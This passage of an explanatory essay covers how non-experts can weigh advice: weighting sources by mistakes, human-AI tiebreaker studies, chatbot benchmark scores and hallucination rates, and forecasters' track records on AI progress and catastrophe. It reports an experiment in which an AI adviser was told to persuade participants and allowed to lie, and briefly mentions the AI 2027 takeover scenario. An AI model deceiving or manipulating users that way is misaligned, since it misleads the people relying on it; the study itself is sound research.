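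The voter would face the same difficulty. In Field's survey, respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried, so the voter would get a higher estimate by counting only people who know the arguments for AI risk than by counting all machine learning researchers. He could defend either choice. Lewis thinks controversy among experts is a reason not to be confident in either side, which is sensible but leaves the voter without much of an estimate.

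Habryka also thought that it is possible to do much better than the average expert opinion, because some people reason much better than others. He would give a lot of weight to a friend whose methods he knew to be good, even if professors of international relations disagreed. Lewis asked for evidence that such friends are right more often. Lewis's position is the stronger one for a novice, because she may lack the skill to judge someone's methods, and people tend to overrate the reasoning of those they like.

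Finally, Habryka worried that if everyone mainly copies everyone else, errors can spread the way panics do. Lewis's answer is to keep two opinions, one based only on the arguments and one that also accounts for what everyone else thinks. You can then work on the first while acting on the second.

### Weighting sources by their mistakes

You can consult several sources and give some more weight than others. Computer scientists who study *prediction with expert advice* have a method for doing this when you face a long series of questions and learn the right answer after each one. Arora, Hazan and Kale, in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, illustrate it with an investor who predicts each morning whether a stock will rise or fall, after listening to several experts who may not know what they are talking about.

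Each source starts with a weight of 1. On each question, you give the answer that has more total weight behind it. When you learn the truth, you update the weights:

new weight = old weight × (1 − ε) if the source was wrong

new weight = old weight if the source was right

The number ε, which is at most ½, sets how much a mistake costs. Here is an example with three sources and ε = ½:

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Answers of A, B, C | Weighted answer | Truth |
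|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, no, no | no (2 to 1) | yes |
| 2 | 1, ½, ½ | no, no, yes | no (1½ to ½) | no |
| 3 | 1, ½, ¼ | yes, no, no | yes (1 to ¾) | yes |

In the third round, A outweighs B and C together, so you answer correctly where a simple majority vote would have been wrong. Over the three rounds, you make one mistake instead of the two a majority vote would have made.

The method also comes with a guarantee. If there are N sources and the best of them makes m mistakes, then your own number of mistakes M satisfies:

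M ≤ 2(1 + ε)m + (2 ln N)/ε

Each time you are wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so the total falls to at most (1 − ε/2) times its previous value. After you make M mistakes, the total is at most N(1 − ε/2)^M. But the best source, after m mistakes of its own, still has a weight of (1 − ε)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. So if the best source makes few mistakes, you can't make very many.

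If your answers are predictable, you can't guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best source. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves this with one source that always answers A and another that always answers B. An adversary who can predict your answers can make you wrong every time, while one of the two sources is wrong at most half the time. You can remove this factor of 2 by picking a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and giving its answer. Your expected number of mistakes is then at most (1 + ε)m + (ln N)/ε, where m is the number of mistakes the best source makes, N is the number of sources, and ε sets how much you reduce a source's weight after each mistake.

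*Regret* is how many more mistakes you make than the best source. With the best choice of ε, your expected regret is at most 2√(m ln N), where N is the number of sources and m is the number of mistakes the best one makes. If you have three sources and the best is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, the bound is about 21, so you should expect at most about 121 mistakes, even though you didn't know at the start which source was best.

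Unlike the calculation with likelihood ratios, this guarantee holds even if the sources tend to make the same mistakes. But it only ensures that you will do nearly as well as the best source, so you can still do badly if all of them are bad. It is also useful only over many questions. In the three-round example, the first formula allows up to four mistakes, so it guarantees nothing.

Most importantly, you have to find out who was right in order to adjust the weights. Someone who uses several chatbots to write spreadsheet formulas can see which formulas work and adjust the weights every day. The woman asking about a kidney stone has only one question, so she can't adjust her weights this way. The voter may wait thirty years for his first result, and until then he can't adjust his weights unless he scores his researchers on shorter-term forecasts, as the sections on track records discuss.

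Researchers have adapted these methods to language models. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, weight each model's vote by its predictive power and update the weights after each response. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) covers the case where the algorithm requests feedback on only some of the answers. This takes fewer resources to run, but the algorithm still needs some feedback to learn.

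### Judging separately, then comparing

Without feedback, you can still control the order you collect opinions in. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual one, a person sees the AI system's recommendation and then decides. In the other, a person and the system judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI advice breaks the tie.

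The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, judging whether reviews were positive or genuine, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers calculated how the tiebreaker method would have done by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI advice, rather than testing it live.

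The tiebreaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

It did better because people handled disagreement with the AI badly. When the AI was right and a person's own judgment was wrong, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. People rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, compared with 47% for tiebreakers. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so keeping their own answers caused people more errors than it prevented.

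This partly supports Raz, since people who mixed the advice with their own opinions often rejected good answers. But in some datasets, people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI alone, so deferring to it entirely would have lowered their accuracy.

For novices, the important result comes from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was 87% accurate, and people on their own managed only 51%, little better than a coin flip. In three of the versions of this task that came with AI explanations, the tiebreaker method did worse than simply showing people the advice and the explanation. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the method's accuracy when everyone's mistakes are independent. With a person's accuracy p and the AI's accuracy q, it is:

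pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

With these figures the formula gives an accuracy of about 69%, far below the 87% someone would get by always believing the AI. If the people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, it gives about 90%, which is better than any of them alone.

So the woman should not count her own guess or a friend's as one of the votes. She could count a doctor's opinion, and she should ask for it before mentioning what the chatbot recommended. A second chatbot would be cheaper, but its vote adds less if the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, which a later section examines.

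## Track records of AI systems

How much weight a chatbot's answer deserves depends on how often the chatbot is right. Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, track records suit AI systems best. A testing company can put the same 3,000 questions to every leading chatbot at little cost, which nobody can do with every urologist in a city. Comparing how the urologists' patients fared could mislead, because the best urologists may get the hardest cases. The woman with the pain in her side needs no medical knowledge to use the chatbots' test results, but she does have to trust whoever ran the test, which a later section discusses.

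### From past questions to a new one

An AI system's past score is good evidence of how well it will answer a non-expert's question only if she uses the same version as the testers and asks the same kind of question in the same way.

New versions of AI systems come out often, and a newer one can be worse at some things. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than GPT-6.1 Sol but 14 points lower on one question-answering test, because it more often left out key facts. GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced GPT-6 Sol after only seven days. Someone who looked up their chatbot's score in the spring may be using a different model by autumn.

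The best system overall may not be the best in a particular field. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including health and law. Three companies each had a model that came first in at least one field.

The wording of a request can affect an AI system's accuracy. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) asked models for the probability of various future events, then asked again by having them write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. The models saw the same news articles both times. Lu measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. OpenAI's o3 was the best model when Lu asked directly,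 with a score of 0.135. With the story, its score worsened to 0.199 and it fell to fifth place. These models are old by now, but people still ask chatbots for advice in many different ways, and a published score covers only the way the testers chose.

### Why a user's own trial tells her little

The woman could avoid some of these problems by testing the two chatbots herself. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, and she asks each ten questions. The worse chatbot will score at least as well as the better one about 38% of the time, and higher about 16% of the time.

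The reason is that ten questions produce a small expected lead and a lot of luck. On average the better chatbot gets 10 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 1 more question right. The standard deviation of that lead, which measures how much it typically varies from one trial to the next, is √(10 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)), or about 1.6. The lead grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the luck grows only with its square root:

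| Questions to each chatbot | Expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that the worse one ties or wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 3% |
| 200 | 20 | 7.1 | 0.3% |

The table might suggest that 50 or 100 questions are enough. But she doesn't know beforehand that one chatbot is better, and two equally good chatbots will also rarely get exactly the same score. She needs a gap too large for luck to explain. Statisticians usually ask for a test that finds a false difference only 5% of the time and a real one 80% of the time. For two sources with accuracies p and q, the number of questions that each must answer is then roughly:

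n ≈ 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ (p − q)²

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this gives about 200 questions. With 92% and 90%, it gives about 3,200. She needs fewer if she asks both chatbots the same questions and they tend to make the same mistakes, because then only the questions on which they differ matter. If the better chatbot got everything right that the worse one did, about 80 questions would be enough to detect the gap between 90% and 80%.

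A novice comparing two chatbots also has to know the right answers. She can grade them on medical facts she knows or can look up, but those questions are probably easy enough that both chatbots get them right. She could also test them on past illnesses of her own that were eventually diagnosed, but few people have had 200 illnesses to ask about.

### Knowing when it does not know

Two AI systems may get the same number of questions right, but on the rest, one may admit that it doesn't know while the other makes up answers. This difference matters more to novices than to experts, because novices usually can't tell a guess from a well-founded answer.

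AA-Omniscience, the test that Jackson and colleagues built for Artificial Analysis, measures this. It consists of difficult factual questions with short, exact answers. The models cannot search the web, and the testers tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another AI model then marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The test yields an accuracy score and a second figure, which the company calls the hallucination rate:

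accuracy = right ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, although only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, was more accurate. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

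It is easy to misread a rate of 59% as meaning that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% means that it gets about 21 of the other 35 wrong. Here is how the October results work out per 100 questions, in rounded figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Share of right-or-wrong answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
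| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

(The accuracy of Opus follows from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.)

Opus answers the most questions correctly, but an answer from Argon is more likely to be right. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero. If a wrong answer loses less than about half a point, perhaps because the user can easily check it, Opus is the best choice. If it loses more than about four points, Argon is best, and in between, Carbon is. The woman deciding about a scan can ask a doctor if the chatbot declines to answer, whereas a wrong answer might harm her, so she has reason to prefer a system that gives fewer right answers but also fewer wrong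 ones.

Systems have improved a lot on this test since Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025. At that time, only three of the 36 models got more questions right than wrong, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth.

The test has several limits for someone choosing a chatbot. Few users tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, and most chatbots can now search the web. The questions concern obscure facts, and a model that declines to name an obscure fact may still give confident and bad advice about a pain in the side. Results also depend on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, gave Argon's rate as 15%. A month later it was 4%, because Artificial Analysis had corrected ambiguous questions in the test, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Some of Argon's wrong answers in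 September may therefore have been reasonable. A user should compare two systems only on the same version of a test.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% for the same model.

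Both figures were accurate. A model takes such a test through a *harness*, the software that gives it the puzzles, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness and the higher one from a harness adapted to the company's models (EconoTimes, 2026).

The same thing happened in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it reached 100%, but only with a special setup. So someone who compares OpenAI's best-known score with another model's score on the standard setup may overrate Astra.

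The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but the adapted one may better predict what a customer gets from a product OpenAI built around its own model. An ordinary user's phone app differs from both setups, since it has its own harness and hidden instructions and may run the model at a lower effort setting than the testers used. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's two scores, these differences can matter as much as the choice of model.

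### Leaked questions

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web. If a test's questions and answers are also online, a model may have learned the answers, like a student who has seen the exam paper. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of unseen questions of a certain kind, but a quarter of the test has leaked and the model has memorized those answers. It will score 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%, the same as a model that can answer 70% without the leak. A non-expert who relies on this score will overrate the model on questions that were not on the test.

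Researchers can check whether leaked test questions have inflated a model's score by testing it on new questions of the same difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions for a popular test of school mathematics. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time did about as well as on the originals. Leaks had therefore inflated some scores, but they did not explain most of the models' performance.

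Testing companies now keep many of their questions secret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the published questions from AA-Omniscience and reported that 60% of its overall index now depended on private questions or answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions for the revised AA-Omniscience. Outsiders can't check private questions for errors. The secrecy is also incomplete, because a tester usually has to send the questions to a company's servers to score its model.

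### Do users learn which system to trust?

Most people never look at test scores and instead form an impression of a chatbot by using it for a while. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how good such impressions are.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were tricky, and people got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI model told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded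 how often people switched to its answer on that last question.

Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but not in the second (128 students). In the third (420 students), researchers randomly assigned participants to get this feedback or not, and chose as each person's last question the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Half of all participants in this experiment got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online got feedback and talked either to an AI model or to another participant.

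| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

With feedback, people relied much less on an AI that had been wrong. Without it, four wrong answers in a row did the AI's influence no measurable harm. (The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment was small enough to be chance.)

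People without feedback still had some sense of the AI's accuracy, but this did not make them more cautious on the last question. In the third experiment, they deferred to the AI in 81% of the earlier disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, probably because they had firm opinions of their own on these questions. In the second, they rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer errors.

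People also began with a lot of trust in the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants deferred to the AI in 83% of their first disagreements with it, before it had any track record, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust as they see mistakes, rather than building it up from a cautious start. If so, a person who never learns of the mistakes will keep trusting the AI as much as she did at first.

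Feedback could also mislead people. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, and two thirds of the people who had seen it get four out of four right gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of. Four right answers are weak evidence, because a source that is right only 70% of the time will get four out of four about 24% of the time.

The experiments show that people can talk to an AI that is always wrong and not find out. They don't show how often chatbots mislead people in daily life, because this AI was told to persuade and allowed to lie, and ordinary chatbots are not. Real feedback is also worse than in the experiments, where it was immediate and clear. The woman, for example, may pass her stone without ever learning whether the scan was necessary.

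A person who wants a track record from her own use therefore has to keep one deliberately. She could write down the chatbot's answers that she will later be able to check, such as how to make a repair or fill in a form, and after a few months count how many were right. She would then have some evidence of how reliable the chatbot is on repairs and forms, but not much evidence of how reliable it is on medical questions, such as those about kidney stones.

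### A good model can still give its users bad results

Even an AI system with an excellent record may help users less than that record suggests. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to read medical scenarios written by doctors, name the likely condition and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

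When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in about 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%, which was no better than the group without them. Participants often left out important details when describing the scenario, and when the model did mention the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

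Today's models are much better than these and may ask more questions, but the experiment shows why a medical test score can mislead a patient. The test gives the model a complete description of the case, while a patient has to describe it without knowing which details matter. It would help the woman to describe everything about her pain, including what seems irrelevant, and to ask the chatbot what other information it needs.

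### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Another way to prevent leaks is to ask about future events because, as Lu points out, a model cannot have memorized an outcome that came after its training. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probabilities from AI systems and scores them once the outcomes are known. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data series such as stock prices. The others come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people forecast or bet on events.

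In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction sites, which often require judgment about one-off events.

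"Statistically indistinguishable" does not mean equally accurate. For Cassi's system, the institute reported a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. That is a good reason not to call either one more accurate, but they could still differ. With only ten questions each, for example, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that is right 90% of the time.

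Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, replied within weeks with *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The superforecasters and the newest AI systems have not answered the same questions, so the institute has to estimate how the humans would have done. The institute itself had said that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also complained that the forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although its own research had found that teams do better. These are fair objections to the claim of parity, and they suggest that the comparison understates what the best human teams can do.

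Good Judgment's other main objection is that the AI systems may be copying prediction markets. Earlier research by the institute found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system can therefore get a good forecasting record by repeating market prices, though it is unclear how much the top systems do this. Copying matters little to a novice if a market covers her question, just as Max's friends could rely on his mathematics because it came from Andrew. But if no market covers her question, a record built by copying would not show how well the system is likely to do.

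Short contests can't settle which forecaster is better either. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a spring 2026 tournament of about fifty questions in which humans came first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer tournament, Preseen's system was around fortieth. Lu cites a calculation that over 50 questions, a forecaster whose estimates contain a lot of random error will beat a perfect one 24% of the time. Alexander concluded that the best humans and the best AI systems were too close to tell apart, which seems about right for mid-2026. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

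For the voter, it matters more which questions the record covers. He could ask one of these systems for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within thirty years and get a number in a few minutes. But the system's record comes mainly from questions that resolve within months, and Alexander notes that there is much less evidence about how such systems do on long-term or very unusual events. He asked two of them for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with computer-based checks on data centers, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander supports such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, though he admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views. The voter can guard against rejecting forecasts because he dislikes them by deciding which questions a system's record covers before he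 asks it for an answer.

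## Track records of people who predict where AI is going

The voter wants a track record for each of his two researchers. He can't give them a test of 3,000 questions, so he has to use their past public predictions. Most public predictions about AI are too vague to mark right or wrong.

### What makes a prediction scorable

To score a prediction, you need a date, a threshold that anyone can check, and a probability. Without a date, the forecaster can always say the event is still to come, and without a threshold, people can argue about whether it has happened. The probability matters because a forecaster who said 55% and was wrong should lose much less credit than one who said 95%.

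Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He gave a date but no test of intelligence, and "increasingly likely" could mean 20% or 80%. By most readings he was wrong, since AI systems at the end of 2025 still failed at much of the work that ordinary people do. A defender could point to the many exams on which these systems beat nearly everyone.

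Skeptics make vague predictions too. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers prizes for solving the Millennium Prize Problems, said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, two months later. The president gave no date, so his prediction was not strictly refuted, but few listeners would have taken "very far away" to mean fifteen months.

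Even careful forecasters struggle to define milestones that outsiders can check. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research, with disastrous results. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) is one of the regular revisions to its expected dates, and moved them slightly earlier. One milestone in these forecasts is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. That is much clearer than "human-level AI", but outsiders can't easily find out which a company would choose. Updating is good practice, but it means that anyone grading the forecasters has to go back to what they said in 2025.

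### One question, scored

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high school students. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level on it. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their Brier scores on this question are:

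superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955

domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly. The likelihood ratio in favor of the experts is 0.086 ÷ 0.023, or about 3.7. If the voter had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress, he should now be about 79% confident that the experts do.

That overstates what he has learned, because the calculation assumes that one of the two pictures is right. When something happens that both groups called very unlikely, the natural conclusion is that both were wrong. Someone who had said 50% would beat the experts by almost 6 to 1.

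If AI had failed to win gold, the ratio would have favored the superforecasters, but only by 0.977 ÷ 0.914, or about 1.07. It would take about twenty such outcomes to cancel the effect of one gold medal. Someone who always predicts that nothing much will happen can therefore have an excellent record for years and lose most of it after a single unexpected event.

Luck also played a part in the medal. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If the organizers had set two problems as hard as the sixth, there would probably have been no gold medal, and 2.3% would have looked like a good forecast.

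In early 2022, the commentators Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked one "bit" of credibility, meaning that anyone weighing their opinions should double the odds in favor of the winner. People discussed the bet under the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky, who is more worried about catastrophe than Christiano, won. Doubling the odds is sensible for one good forecast about the speed of AI progress, but the medal has little bearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

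### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century, and could earn money by persuading each other.

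The institute reported the long-run results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

(The expert figure in the last row comes from the AI specialists.)

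The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, and months of argument changed few minds. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes risks from AI very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain.

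The superforecasters and the experts did differ by subject. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. Language models improving faster than expected probably explains all four results, so the voter should treat them as little more than one surprise. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, but that would be right only if the four questions were independent.

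On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, but the superforecasters came closer. The superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. So the superforecasters may simply have expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate.

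Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly.

### Are accurate forecasters more worried, or less?

The tournament's organizers hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts were more believable. So far they can't, because the institute found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

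A modest connection could still exist. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, luck affects each person's score enough to hide one. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

Other measures of skill give conflicting results. Participants who were best at predicting what the others would say gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. But in the comments on the institute's announcement, one reader named several forecasters and groups who had done well in more than one year of a separate contest, and noted that at least three of them gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and to sharing these forecasters' views.

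Near-term results might never settle the matter. The tournament's researchers found surprisingly high agreement between the participants most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides give some event next year a 30% chance, the outcome won't favor either side's view. The voter would learn a lot about how well each side forecasts from a thousand such questions, but nothing about which side is right about extinction.

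Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. They think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the answer will come too late to embarrass them. That may be right, but the pattern also fits an honest belief that AI will be useful and fairly safe until it becomes much more capable than people. Someone who believes that should make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. People who say the long-run risk is close to zero are also unlikely to be embarrassed by the answer.

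### Forecasting AI in 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict where AI would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI compared the answers of 421 forecasters with what happened.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
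| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

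The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% early in the survey, and some participants probably knew this. But the forecasters did well on most of the tests. They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. A few predicted that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the top problem, partly because they expected alarm about jobs and AI safety.

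They also put the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

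Most of the forecasters AI Digest surveyed were worried about AI. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030. Those who expected it later forecast slightly more accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant. So a good score in this survey is no reason to prefer a forecaster's opinion on when human-level AI will arrive. The survey also had too few skeptics to show whether worried people forecast better than skeptics.

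### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks hundreds of experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. Some of its early forecasts already look too low.

In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). AI did it in 2026. A quarter of the experts had given at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter had given 10% or less, so the question separates them quite well.

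The 2027 forecast is hard to score, however, because the prize's rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and receiving the award, and some experts gave low numbers for that reason. A forecast of 10% by 2027 scores 0.81, which is very bad, if the question depends on the proofs, but 0.01, which is very good, if it depends on the award. A reader who sees only the 10% can't tell how much of the low number came from doubt about AI and how much from knowledge of the rules.

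The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions of the longest software task AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The medians could be right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

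Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake in an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters in that experiment underestimated progress on tests such as a set of hard math problems. Forecasters don't always underestimate progress, as the SWE-Bench forecast shows, but underestimates have been more common.

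The panel will decide the answers to some questions by vote. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave 80% and, if the panel does agree, an even chance that it does so by 2050. Voting gives a definite answer to a question about a vague concept, but forecasters then have to predict what the panelists will think as well as what AI will do.

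### From benchmarks to catastrophe

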